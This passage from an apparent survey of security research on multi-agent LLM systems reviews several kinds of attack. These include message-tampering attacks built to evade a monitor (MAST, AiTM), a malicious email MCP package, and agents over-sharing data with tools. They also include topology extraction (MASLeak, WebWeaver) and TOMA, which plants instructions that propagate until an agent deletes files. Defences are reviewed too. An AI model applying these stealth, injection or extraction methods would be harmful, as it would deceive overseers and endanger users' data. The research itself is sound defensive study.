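AiTM argues openly with its victim, so a monitor that reads the messages could notice the attack. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents MAST, which spreads the attack over several smaller changes. MAST controls some of the links between agents and watches the system over a long period. An attacking model reads the task and chooses an overall goal. In each round of messages, it either picks an agent and a change that advances the goal, or does nothing. A separate step rewrites the message, keeping it close to the original in meaning and wording so that the change is harder to detect.

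In the laptop purchase, an attacker might first edit the researcher's report to present the eight-week delivery time as an estimate. In the next round, the attacker could change the planner's question about delivery to one about price. Neither change decides the purchase, but together they favour the laptop with the slow delivery.

An untrained model plans such sequences badly, so the researchers trained one by Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. The search treats each possible change as a branch and tries out many sequences. It has to divide its attempts between branches that have worked well and branches it has hardly tried, and it does so by following the branch with the highest value of

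v + c √(ln N / n)

where *v* is the branch's average value so far, *n* the number of times the search has tried it, *N* the number of visits to the point where it starts, and *c* a constant, here 0.6. Suppose one branch has an average of 0.6 after 20 attempts and another has 0.5 after two. With 22 visits in total, they score 0.84 and 1.25, so the search tries the second branch again. GPT-4o estimates how much damage each change does.

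The finished search tree contains many pairs of changes that start from the same situation, where one change is clearly better for the attacker. Three rounds of training, each on about 20,000 such pairs, made the model more likely to choose the better change.

The tests of MAST covered six sets of tasks in programming, research and general knowledge. The agents used Llama-3.1-70B and the attacker used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, with stealth scores in brackets. A high stealth score means a monitor, also based on Llama-3.1-70B, found few problems in the messages.

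| Attack | Flat | Chain | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | 80.3 (73.4) | 83.0 (74.1) | 85.3 (74.1) |
| AiTM, targeted | 66.6 (38.1) | 74.5 (34.5) | 60.5 (35.2) |
| AiTM, refusal | 69.3 (19.8) | 73.1 (22.1) | 65.9 (21.0) |

MAST had a higher success rate than AiTM in 16 of the 18 combinations of task and layout. AiTM did better in the other two, both with the chain layout. The gap in stealth is larger and more consistent.

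The success rates cannot be compared fairly, however. An attempt counts as successful if the final output shows the attacker's goal. MAST chooses its own goal for each task, while AiTM has to reach a fixed one, so some of MAST's advantage may come from picking goals that are easy to reach. Some of the benefit of training, which raised success on the general-knowledge questions from 36.3 to 80.7 per cent, may come from this too. GPT-4o without this training reached 53.7 per cent as the attacking model.

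### What the layout changes

Both studies found the chain more vulnerable to AiTM than the flat or fully connected layout. In a three-agent chain, the last agent receives messages only from the second, so an attacker who controls the second agent's output controls all the information the last agent has about the task. In a discussion, an agent can compare the victim's message with another agent's.

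This advantage depends on which agent the attacker chooses. In the fully connected layout, the agents spoke in a fixed order, and the main experiment attacked the second of three. When He, Lin and colleagues attacked the third instead, success on shifted biology answers under AutoGen rose from 43.9 to 95.3 per cent, slightly more than in the chain. Nobody spoke after the third agent who could have corrected it. In the tree, moving the attack from a child to its parent raised success from 40.7 to 67.4 per cent. (Camel's figures are less useful here, because two of the paper's tables assign them to opposite layouts.)

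In the MAST experiments, the hierarchy protected the system against AiTM, but MAST succeeded more often in the hierarchy than in any other layout. This is probably because MAST can tamper with several links and return to the same claim in a later round, so a correction higher in the hierarchy does not end the attack. Evo-Attacker, which altered one agent's tool results, did the least damage in a hierarchy. A layout can therefore limit an attacker who controls one position but not one who controls several.

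The laptop company's star network is vulnerable because an attacker who intercepts the messages to the planner controls everything it learns from the researcher and the buyer. Intercepting the messages to the researcher is less useful, since it leaves the buyer's reports intact.

### Who could hold these positions

Liu and colleagues found real operators of intermediaries that can read or rewrite what agents send. The MAST researchers and He, Lin and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker had access and tested what the attacker could do with it.

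| Study | Access the attacker needs | Tool operator | Message service | Network attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Requests to a model and its replies | No | Only if it also relays model requests | Not while TLS is intact |
| AiTM | All messages to one agent, with the power to replace them | Only if agents write to each other through the tool | Yes | Only on an unprotected link |
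| MAST | Several links, for many rounds | Only if agents write to each other through the tool | Yes | Only on several unprotected links |

An attacker therefore cannot carry out any of these attacks through an ordinary search tool. An attacker could carry out AiTM through a shared mailbox or task board if the agents used it to send each other their reports. A model router could also be used for AiTM, because an agent's program sends the messages the agent has received to the model as part of its context, and the router could change them there. Neither study of messages tested a router.

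Not every system gives an attacker a place to intercept messages between agents. The MAST paper acknowledges that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mainly pass messages within running programs, with no network connection to intercept. If the company runs its three agents in one program, an attacker would have to break into that program or control something outside it, such as the router. A link to the supplier's own agent does cross the internet, and an outsider on that link who cannot get past the encryption can still attempt traffic analysis.

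## Reading the data that agents hand to tools

A tool's operator can read the calls that agents send to the tool, including the arguments they fill in, while an outsider on an encrypted link has to guess what the agents are doing. What the operator learns from a passive attack therefore depends on what the agents write in those calls.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In 2025 its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub that let agents send mail through the service. A developer with the account name phanpak copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. According to The Hacker News, phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. That version still sent each email as the agent had asked, but one new line of code also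 sent a blind copy to an address at giftshop.club, which seems to have been another of the developer's projects.

The security company Koi found the line after its monitoring software flagged a change in the package's behaviour. The developer didn't respond to Koi's request for an explanation, but soon deleted the package from npm. Existing installations kept working and sending blind copies. Koi published its report on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A day later, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the same version and method.

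Postmark said it had no involvement with the package, had not published its server on npm before the incident, and had found no effect on its own service. It advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any credentials they had sent by email.

Both companies say the attacker built trust over 15 harmless versions. If The Hacker News has the dates right, all of them appeared within about two days, so few users could have used the tool for long before it changed.

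### How many emails the author received

Nobody has published a count of the copied emails. The code shows what the package did, and The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. The often-repeated figure of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is an estimate by Koi, which multiplied three numbers:

1,500 downloads a week × 20 per cent in active use × 10 to 50 emails a day

The first two figures give 300, which Koi treats as the number of organisations affected. This assumes every download came from a different organisation, although one company may install a package many times. It also assumes everyone who downloaded the package had the malicious version. Koi calls the 20 per cent conservative but gives no data for it or for the number of emails. If 5 per cent of the downloads were in use and each user sent two emails a day, the same calculation would give 150 emails a day.

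The total of 1,643 downloads also means that the weekly rate of 1,500 can have lasted for little more than a week. (Infosecurity Magazine bases the 300 organisations on 15,000 users, which must be a slip, because 20 per cent of 15,000 is 3,000.)

### Why the attack is passive towards the agents

Suppose the company's buyer had ordered the laptops through postmark-mcp. The buyer would have supplied Northfield's address, a subject and a text, and the tool would have reported the email as sent. Northfield would have received the same email as from an honest tool, since recipients do not see blind copies. The attack is passive towards the agents because it would not have changed the probabilities of the buyer's context, its next decision or the supplier's answer.

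The tool altered only the request it passed to Postmark's delivery service, adding an extra recipient. If the record of honest components includes that service, the records differ and the attack is active at that point. Users could therefore find the attack in their email logs even though nothing in their agents' records looked wrong. The package ran on its users' machines, so its author needed a way to get the data out. The firm that runs the search server doesn't need one, because the researcher's queries already arrive on its machines.

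The developer of postmark-mcp could not read everything the buyer knew. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) lists the genuine server's four tools, which send an email with or without a template, list the templates, and report delivery statistics. None reads an inbox. The order would have shown the developer that the company was buying 200 laptops at $1,120 each, but not that it would have paid $1,200, because the buyer never wrote that down.

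### Data the tool needs and data it does not

An email tool needs a recipient and a text, and sometimes the text has to include a secret. A password-reset email, for example, must contain the reset link, and anyone who receives a copy can try to use it, so more careful agents would not have protected such emails from postmark-mcp.

Agents can also include secrets that the task doesn't require in a tool call. For example, the buyer might have mentioned its ceiling to explain why it wanted a discount, but the email would have reached Northfield without that sentence. Researchers call this over-sharing. It happens with honest tools too, and usually nobody exploits it, so it is not itself an attack. But it determines how much a passive attacker can learn beyond what the task requires agents to share.

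In a demonstration, El Yagoubi and colleagues built an investment adviser from three agents and deliberately gave it a bad procedure. The agents had to check a client's bank account number with a calculator, which has no use for that number. The system ran once with each of five models, and all but GPT-4o put private data into tool arguments.

### What AgentLeak measured

The AgentLeak benchmark tests for over-sharing on a larger scale. It has 1,000 scenarios, 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. For every scenario, two specialists in the field rated whether the task required each piece of private data, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely). The agents may disclose a piece of data only if both specialists rated it 3 or higher.

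El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario twice with each of five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegates to a worker. After they excluded incomplete runs, 4,979 pairs remained. They then checked each channel for forbidden fields in three ways. They searched for unique marker strings planted in the data and for recognisable formats such as credit card numbers, and they had a small language model judge whether a text revealed a field in other words, for instance by mentioning diabetes treatment instead of the diagnostic code.

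The third test matters most, accounting for 184 of the 226 leaks in the paper's breakdown by type. That breakdown covers only a small part of the data, since more than 3,400 runs leaked through messages alone. On a separate set of labelled texts, the judge missed 7.4 per cent of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of harmless texts. The researchers call their leak rates lower bounds because of the missed leaks, but the false alarms push the rates up.

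The table gives the share of two-agent runs in which at least one forbidden field appeared in the channel, in per cent.

| Model | Final output | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2 | 75.3 |
| Mistral Large | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| All five | 27.2 | 68.8 |

There is less evidence on leaks through tool arguments, which a tool's operator would read. In a separate test with 100 scenarios per model, the share of scenarios with leaks ranged from 62 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 86 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which leaked by far the least in its messages, leaked to tools in 74 per cent. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that models may leak to tools because they treat a tool as part of their own workspace and not as someone else's computer.

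Messages contained forbidden data in 69.3 per cent of runs without an attack, 70.6 per cent with a weak attacker and 66.3 per cent with a strong one, so someone who could read the messages would learn about as much from ordinary runs as from attacked ones. Elsewhere, the paper reports rates of 28 to 35 per cent in a small test of four frameworks and attributes the difference from the overall 68.8 per cent to attacks. The similar rates with and without an attack contradict that explanation, and the scenarios probably differ in some other way.

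### One agent or several

Dividing the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2 per cent of runs to 27.2 per cent. But the two agents leaked in 68.9 per cent of runs when messages and shared memory are also counted. Every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the final output, so memory did not raise this total.

Dividing the task between two agents therefore leaks less than using a single agent to a person who sees only the final output, but more to an observer of the whole system, because the two agents have to tell each other about the task. The researchers point out that the coordinator received a more structured task than the single agent, so the safer output may come partly from the wording of the prompts.

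These figures do not settle the question for a tool's operator, because the total for single agents includes only the final output and omits the arguments they send to tools. If the researchers had counted tool arguments for both single-agent and multi-agent systems, the gap might have been much smaller.

In 41.7 per cent of all runs, the final output was clean but another channel leaked. Since 68.9 per cent of runs leaked in at least one channel, checking only final outputs would have missed about 61 per cent of the runs that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). The abstract incorrectly states that such a check misses 41.7 per cent of violations.

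Most of these leaks stayed inside the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between sharing more than the task requires, the greater risk this creates, and an actual breach, in which data reaches somebody who should not have it. AgentLeak mainly measures the first, so an unnecessary medical record in a message counts as a leak even if nobody outside the clinic ever sees it. A forbidden field in a tool argument is closer to a breach because it leaves the system, but it is an actual breach only if the tool's operator had no right to the data.

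### From a leak rate to an observer's gain

Suppose the buyer includes the ceiling in a share *q* of its emails, whatever the ceiling is, and gives no hint in the rest. With four equally likely ceilings, someone who reads one email gains 0.75*q*, by the same calculation as for the supplier who asked about the budget. A passive attacker can't change *q*, which depends on the agent's habits, and learns nothing about the ceiling from an agent that never over-shares.

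AgentLeak's rates cannot be used directly as *q*, because they count runs in which any forbidden field leaked. The median scenario has 26 forbidden fields. If each leaked independently, a 3.7 per cent chance per field would be enough to produce a 62 per cent chance of at least one leak, since 1 − 0.963²⁶ is about 0.62. If the agent sent either the whole file or nothing, every field would leak in 62 per cent of runs. If the ceiling were one of those fields, the observer would gain about 3 percentage points in the first case and 47 in the second. The true gain is probably between these two figures, but AgentLeak's large-scale results do not record which fields leaked.

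An observer may also learn from hints. Ogundoyin and Ikram checked 179,098 cases for protected values that someone could work out even though no agent had disclosed them, either from one channel or by combining two channels or two agents' views. Their judge model flagged 550 cases, but when they examined these by hand, all were false alarms. This is reassuring about exact values such as account numbers. But a hint like the word "premium" in the researcher's query would not have counted, because it only improves the operator's guess.

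### How topology changes who receives a value

AgentLeak's list of permitted fields can vary by channel but not by recipient. Suppose the planner is allowed to send the price ceiling for the laptop to the buyer, which needs it, but not to the researcher, which can work with less. Both messages would use the same channel, so a rule for that channel cannot permit one and forbid the other. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* measures this kind of disclosure, in which a value reaches an agent that isn't permitted to have it.

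Ogundoyin and Ikram took their 485 scenarios from AgentLeak and followed one protected value in each. The agents they added in the five larger layouts had no permission to see it. The main tests used the model Qwen3-32B in LangGraph, a framework in which agents work from a shared state. Without an attacker, the value reached at least one added agent in the following share of scenarios:

| Layout | Agents | Reached an added agent (%) |
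|---|---|---|
| Star | 7 | 35.3 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 4 | 45.6 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 7 | 44.1 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 10 | 44.7 |
| Hierarchy | 7 | 49.9 |

The rise from zero with two agents is partly a matter of definition. But the experiment shows that adding agents beyond four made little difference, and that the value reached fewer agents in the star layout than in the others.

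This order did not hold elsewhere. In AutoGen, where agents pass on information by writing messages, the value reached added agents in only 24.7 per cent of scenarios in the hierarchy and 37.5 per cent in the fully connected layouts. The researchers traced much of the difference to relaying. When an AutoGen message had to go through an intermediate agent to reach any added one, the value arrived in 2.8 per cent of runs, compared with 34.0 per cent when an added agent was one step away. In LangGraph the figures were 60.3 and 55.9 per cent, so the extra step gave no protection. This is probably because an agent retelling a task often leaves the value out, while a shared state keeps it available to agents further along.

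The choice of model mattered even more. In the larger layouts, the value reached an added agent in 57 to 66 per cent of scenarios with GPT-5-mini, 21 to 24 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B, and 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely passed on structured data such as phone numbers, but in the hierarchy it disclosed internal notes in 36.4 per cent of cases and criminal records in 63.6 per cent. An agent may identify a phone number as private more easily than a fact that looks like relevant background.

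In longer conversations, agents disclosed the value in 25.9 per cent of the turns in which one agent asked another to confirm it, but in at most 2.7 per cent of other turns. A passive attacker cannot ask for confirmation, but can benefit when an honest agent does.

### Sanitising by recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter called RECONS, which checks each message or tool call before it reaches its destination. It first looks for protected values, using fixed patterns, a program that recognises names and similar items, and a language model for facts stated in ordinary prose. It then checks whether the recipient is allowed to have each value. If not, RECONS encrypts account numbers without changing their format, replaces names with pseudonyms, and rewords sensitive passages. If none of these methods works, it deletes the value.

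They tested it on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. The first column of figures gives the share of forbidden values that still got through, and the second gives the share of permitted values that still reached their recipient.

| Filter | Forbidden values that got through (%) | Permitted values that arrived (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | (see below) |
| Presidio, an open-source privacy filter | 35.5 | 34.7 |
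| Deletion of every detected value | 28.3 | 20.5 |
| RECONS | 29.25 | 94.1 |

RECONS thus stopped about 70 per cent of the forbidden values that would otherwise have got through, slightly fewer than plain deletion, and kept far more of the permitted ones. The second result rests on only 303 permitted values from ten scenarios. (For the runs without a filter, the paper gives 0 per cent permitted values delivered, which is hard to reconcile with its definition, since nothing removed them.)

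Checking the recipient also contributed less than the comparison with plain deletion suggests. When the researchers replaced this check with a fixed list of permitted fields for every recipient, 29.81 per cent of forbidden values got through, an increase of about half a percentage point, and all the permitted values arrived. Most of the advantage over deletion therefore came from simply having a list of permitted fields. A better test would use a corpus with more values that only some agents may receive.

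Ogundoyin and Ikram did not measure whether the agents still completed their tasks after filtering. Instead, they had a model rate how well the filtered text kept its meaning. RECONS scored 83.5 per cent, but plain deletion scored 99.3 per cent, so the rating cannot be a good guide to usefulness, and they do not treat it as one. The closest measurement comes from El Yagoubi and colleagues, who tested a simpler filter on 120 scenarios. It hid every field not permitted in the channel and reduced leakage through messages and memory from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent. Most of the failures occurred where agents legitimately needed to share data.

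RECONS had never detected 95.5 per cent of the forbidden values that got past it. It did worst on tool arguments, where 43.9 per cent of forbidden values got through, compared with 25.2 per cent in messages between agents. Values are harder to recognise in a short data field than in a sentence that explains them. A tool call also doesn't name a receiving agent, so RECONS falls back on a general rule for the field. With postmark-mcp, such a filter could have checked the tool's name and the supplier's address, but not the author who received a copy.

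## Inferring which agents talk to each other

Someone who reads agents' messages or tool calls usually wants the facts in them, such as the laptop ceiling. The text can also reveal the communication topology, because it contains traces of which agent wrote it and whose work that agent had read.

### Why a topology is worth learning

Choosing which agents should talk to each other takes work, which a competitor can avoid by copying a finished topology. Ten agents have 45 possible two-way links, and the designer can include or leave out each one, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible topologies, or about 35 trillion. Adding links does not always help, since they carry wrong outputs as well as right ones. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu et al.) studies how both spread through sparse and dense topologies. *AMAS* (Leong,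 Li et al.) replaces the hand-made topology with a program that selects one to suit the task.

Knowing the topology also helps an attacker choose which agent to attack. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the topology exposes agents that receive messages from many others or lie on many routes. The Agent-in-the-Middle attack, for example, worked far better on fully connected agents when its victim was the last to speak. An attacker who doesn't know the speaking order can only pick that agent by luck. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues) found that the topology also strongly affects how much private information an attacker can extract from another agent's memory.

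The laptop company's topology has little value as a design, since three agents can form only four connected graphs. But an attacker who knows that the researcher and the buyer both report to the planner knows to intercept the planner's incoming messages.

### Asking the agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that an ordinary user can extract much of a system's design by asking for it. Their attacker sends requests to the first agent and reads the last agent's answer, but sees nothing in between. The request therefore has to spread through the system like a computer worm. It has to reach each agent, get the agent to reveal its name, instructions, tools and predecessors, and keep those details intact until the final answer. For any one agent, the probability of success is

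P(extract) = P(reach) × P(leak | reach) × P(retain | reach and leak)

If each of the three factors is 90 per cent, the attack succeeds 73 per cent of the time. Earlier methods for single agents addressed only the second factor, so they often obtained only the first agent's instructions.

The attacker repeats this with several requests and keeps the details that the answers share, because agents sometimes make up a tool or another agent. The attacker first infers a chain-like topology from the order in which agents appear in the answers, then adds branches using the predecessors that each agent names.

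The later version of the paper, *MASLeak*, reports tests on 810 generated systems with three to six agents each. It scores each recovered topology by the number of changes needed to turn it into the real one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The average scores for four models were between 0.87 and 0.90, after an average of 8.7 requests. A language model that guessed the topology from a description of the system's task scored 0.43, which is a more useful baseline than zero. Chains were easiest to recover. In fully connected systems, the attack counted the agents almost perfectly but scored only about 0.83 with GPT-4o, so most of its errors must have been in the links between agents.

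The attack also recovered the exact topology of eight out of ten example applications for the CrewAI framework. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt systems from the extracted designs, a judge model rated the copies about as highly as the originals. With GPT-4o, the copies scored 3.82 out of 5 and the originals 3.94. The copies also used the stolen instructions and tools, so this does not show how much the topology alone contributed to the copies' scores.

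The attack works only on systems that accept requests from strangers, and the laptop company's system does not. Wang and colleagues also exclude systems in which a central agent decides during the run which agent acts next. In the table of aims and means, the attack belongs with the supplier's questions about the budget.

*CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) infers links less directly, without asking agents whom they work with. Its attack uses requests that bring the agents' intermediate reasoning into the final answer, then measures how closely the pieces are related in meaning. An agent that has read another's work tends to echo it, so closely related outputs suggest a link. The attack achieved an average AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real link higher than a randomly chosen pair of unlinked agents, and guessing would give 0.5.

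### WebWeaver

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Web Weaver*, consider an attacker who controls one agent inside the system. They have in mind research projects in which several universities each contribute an agent, and one university wants to know how the others' agents communicate. It cannot send the opening request as Wang and colleagues' attacker does, because another university starts the work. The attack, WebWeaver, has five steps:

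1. The attacker runs a practice system with known topologies and records every message with its sender and receiver.
2. A classifier learns from these records to recognise the sender of a message.
3. The attacker's agent takes part in the real system and keeps the messages it receives.
4. The classifier names the most likely sender of each message, which gives a list of the agent's neighbours.
5. The attacker works out the links between the remaining agents, either with a second model or by getting the neighbours to hand over their conversations.

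For a message *m*, the classifier estimates P(sender = s | m) for every agent *s* and picks the most probable one. It uses the message's meaning and style, including word length, punctuation and the share of digits and capitals. It also uses the receiver's identity and an estimate of how many links the receiver has, which is already part of the topology.

The classifier's F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 on four sets of tasks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of answers that are right) and recall (the share of right answers found). The agents in these tests had distinct jobs. The largest system included a devil's advocate, a stereotype detector and an agent that put answers into a fixed data format, and their messages are easy to tell apart. Three agents with the same job would probably be harder to tell apart.

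### Filling in the rest of the graph

In a system of ten agents, an attacker who controls one agent knows about only nine of the 45 possible links, which leaves 36 unknown. The laptop system is small enough for the attacker to deduce the rest. If the attacker controlled the researcher, and the researcher heard only from the planner, the buyer would have to be linked to the planner, because WebWeaver assumes that no agent is isolated.

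For larger systems, WebWeaver uses a diffusion model, a type of model best known for generating pictures, to generate a table with a row and a column for each agent. An entry is 1 if the two agents communicate and 0 if they do not. In training, a program adds random noise to the tables of known topologies, and the model learns to remove it. To produce a new table, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

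Left to itself, the model would also overwrite the links that the attacker has already found. Xiong and colleagues prevent this with a mask *M*, a second table with 1 for each known entry and 0 for each unknown one. At every step, the program combines two tables:

x(t − 1) = (1 − M) ⊙ x_pred(t − 1) + M ⊙ x_obs(t − 1)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and *t* counts down to zero. The table x_pred is the model's current guess, and x_obs contains the observed links. The program keeps the model's guess wherever an entry is unknown and puts back the observation everywhere else.

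At each step, the program adds as much noise to the observed entries as the rest of the table has, because the model was trained on tables with that much noise. It draws each observed entry from a normal distribution with mean √ᾱ × *A* and variance 1 − ᾱ, where *A* is the true value and ᾱ rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. When ᾱ is 0.64, the entry for a known link is drawn with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6. After the last step, the program turns every entry into 0 or 1.

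Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that, with an accurate model and enough steps, this procedure draws from the topologies that fit the known links. But several topologies may fit. For example, an agent with one neighbour could be at the end of a chain or on the edge of a star or tree, and the model will more often produce whichever layout was most common in its training examples. The tests used standard layouts like these, so they do not measure how well the method would complete an unusual one.

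### How much WebWeaver recovers

Xiong and colleagues measure success partly by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each agent, the attacker ranks all the others from most to least likely neighbour. A true neighbour in first place counts 1, one in second place 1/2, one in third place 1/3, and so on, and the MRR is the average. If an agent's three true neighbours are ranked 1, 2 and 4, the result is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.583

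Under this definition, even a perfect ranking of three neighbours scores only 0.611. Yet the paper reports an MRR of 1.0 on two sets of tasks, so the researchers may have counted only the highest-ranked true neighbour, as is usual when evaluating search engines. Their figures are therefore most useful for comparing methods within the paper.

The table compares WebWeaver with Wang and colleagues' attack and with CZRL, a general method for completing graphs.

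| Tasks | Wang and colleagues | CZRL | WebWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Factual statements (Fact) | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Stereotypes (Bias) | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

(The same comparison gives F1 scores, but several do not follow from the precision and recall printed beside them.)

The near-zero scores for Wang and colleagues' attack differ greatly from the results in their own paper. Xiong and colleagues explain that the attack depends on agents' names, and it failed almost completely when they also tested it against a filter that removes those names. WebWeaver does not need the names, so its claimed advantage of about 60 per cent "under active defenses" partly reflects a filter that happens to stop the older attack.

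### The passive and active versions

WebWeaver is passive when combined with the diffusion model. The attacker's agent does its normal share of the work, and the honest agents send and receive the same messages as they would if that agent were honest. This version achieved F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.82 for inferring the links between agents.

In the other version, the attacker's agent asks its neighbours for their conversation histories and tells them to pass the request on. The classifier then identifies who sent each message in those histories, which extends the map one step at a time. F1 scores rose to between 0.87 and 1.00. This version is active because the neighbours write messages they would not otherwise have written.

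Xiong and colleagues recommend starting with the active version and switching to the diffusion model only after the requests have repeatedly failed. By then, the neighbours have received several strange requests, which a message log would record. An attacker who wants to leave no trace in the honest agents' records has to use the less accurate diffusion model from the start.

Both versions assume that the attacker knows which agents take part and can collect practice conversations from similar agents. That is plausible for universities that have worked together before, but much less so for a stranger. Xiong and colleagues used one body of conversations for both training and inference, so the practice system matched the target closely. They did not try the attack on a live collaboration. In each test, all the agents ran on the same model, usually a small open one from 2024. A test with a 70-billion-parameter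 model gave the attacker similar or better results. The researchers suggest that larger models keep more strictly to their assigned roles, which makes their messages easier to recognise.

### Whether a tool sees enough

The operator of the company's search server could not use WebWeaver in this form. The classifier needs messages from different senders, but the server receives only the researcher's queries, not the messages sent to the researcher.

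The operator sees traces of other agents' work in the tool arguments, as El Yagoubi and colleagues stress. When the researcher searched for Northfield's price of $1,120, the operator could conclude that some agent was in contact with Northfield and that its information had reached the researcher. But the operator could not tell which route the information took, because in any connected graph with two-way links, information can travel from every agent to every other. The query is therefore compatible with all four connected graphs that the three agents could form.

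The query result may still make some routes more likely than others. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests with AutoGen, a protected value was about twelve times as likely to reach an added agent directly as through another agent. If the company's agents behaved the same way, the query result would multiply the odds of a direct link between buyer and researcher by the same factor. The operator would then draw the wrong conclusion, because the price came through the planner. In LangGraph, where the two rates were almost equal, the result would not help the operator identify the route.

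A tool that several agents share gives its operator more evidence of which agents talk to each other. If the researcher and the buyer both used it, the operator could try to tell them apart by their wording and see which usually acts first. A message board or shared memory would provide even more evidence, since it holds text that agents wrote for each other, which is what WebWeaver's classifier works on. None of these studies tested an attacker who sees only tool calls.

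### From a map to an attack

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a recovered topology to plan an active attack called TOMA. Some agents read web pages or files that an outsider can alter, while others can run commands but never deal with outsiders. TOMA plants an instruction in a page or file that one of the exposed agents will read, then tries to pass it from agent to agent until it reaches one that can run commands.

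The attacker first maps the system through its public interface, much as Wang and colleagues do. A language model merges the answers from several rounds and keeps the majority version when they conflict. Liang and colleagues tested this on five layouts in each of three frameworks, with GPT-4o as the model. The combined F1 score for agents and links averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.89. They conclude that keeping a topology secret is weak protection, because cooperative agents reveal it when asked.

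To choose a route, TOMA models the spread of the planted text. Each agent has a value *T* between 0 (unaffected) and 1 (fully affected), which changes in each round:

new T = T + (1 − T) × (average T of the agents that send to it)^p

Suppose *p* is 1.4 and an agent receives messages from one fully affected and one unaffected agent. Its own value rises from 0 to 0.38 in the first round and to 0.61 in the second. TOMA then adds the values along each possible route, with a discount for distance, and chooses the route with the highest total. Every agent on a route adds to the total, so the method tends to choose long routes. In one mesh (a densely linked layout), it chose a route through seven agents when the shortest had four.

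Across all configurations, the attack succeeded in 40 to 78 per cent of attempts. Liang and colleagues also tested two variants, one with a simpler choice of route and one without any map. Without the map, the first agent to read the planted text broadcast it as widely as possible. The table gives the success rates in per cent for harmful goals, such as deleting files, with DeepSeek-R1 in the LangManus framework.

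| Layout | Planned route | Shortest route | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 50 | 50 | 6 |
| Tree | 58 | 58 | 8 |
| Ring | 56 | 60 | 8 |
| Star | 64 | 44 | 8 |
| Mesh | 48 | 22 | 6 |

The map thus seems to add 42 to 56 percentage points, but it was not the only difference between the attacks. An attacker with the map also knows each agent's role and adapts the text to every agent on the route, whereas a broadcasting attacker does neither. A fairer test would have given the same attack a wrong map, or a list of roles without the links. The planned route's advantage in the star is also puzzling, because an ordinary star has only one route between any two outer agents.

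Liang and colleagues then attacked local copies of two published applications, GPT Researcher and TradingAgents, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. In two of the failures, the planted text ended up only in saved files that no agent read again. In the third, the agents accepted mostly numerical data, which left little room for an instruction.

The same researchers propose T-Guard, a defence that compares what an agent saw on a page with what the agent reports. It lowers its trust in agents whose reports do not match and restricts what they can do, but it does not hide the topology. In tests on Magentic-One, T-Guard reduced the average attack success rate from about 48 to 5.2 per cent. The paper describes this as blocking 94.8 per cent of attacks, but that figure includes the roughly half of attacks that would have failed without the defence. T-Guard stopped about 89 per cent of the attacks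 that would have succeeded.

### Two ways to hide a topology

He, Wen and colleagues propose to show the attacker a false topology. Their system, MIRAGE, keeps the real links for the agents' work and invents a second set of links between the same agents. The invented topology has to respect the order in which the agents act, and every agent's work must still be able to reach the final one. MIRAGE measures its distance from the real topology by the share of links that the two do not have in common:

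ρ = 1 − (links in both) / (links in either)

For example, a chain might have agent 1 send to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. If the invented version has agent 1 send to 3 instead of 2, the two topologies have four distinct links between them and share two, so ρ is 0.5.

MIRAGE then prepares a separate version of the agents' reasoning for anyone who extracts it. A language model edits the reasoning to add signs of influence between agents that are connected only in the invented topology, and rewords passages that would reveal a hidden real link. The agents keep working with the original messages. He, Wen and colleagues report that this makes topology inference much less effective while largely preserving the system's performance.

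MIRAGE has to rewrite the text before the attacker reads it, so this protection assumes that the attacker sees only the final response and any reasoning that a request can get included in it. Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Illusion* that real messages can also leak by other routes, such as direct access to the system's memory. WebWeaver's attacker would pose a similar problem, because an agent inside the system receives the original messages over the real links.

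Illusion assumes that the attacker already has the real messages between agents. It therefore adds links that the task does not need and has agents send plausible messages over them. A program proposes links, tests how much a message over each one would affect its receiver, and adds the least disruptive ones first. After each addition, it checks that the system still behaves as before.

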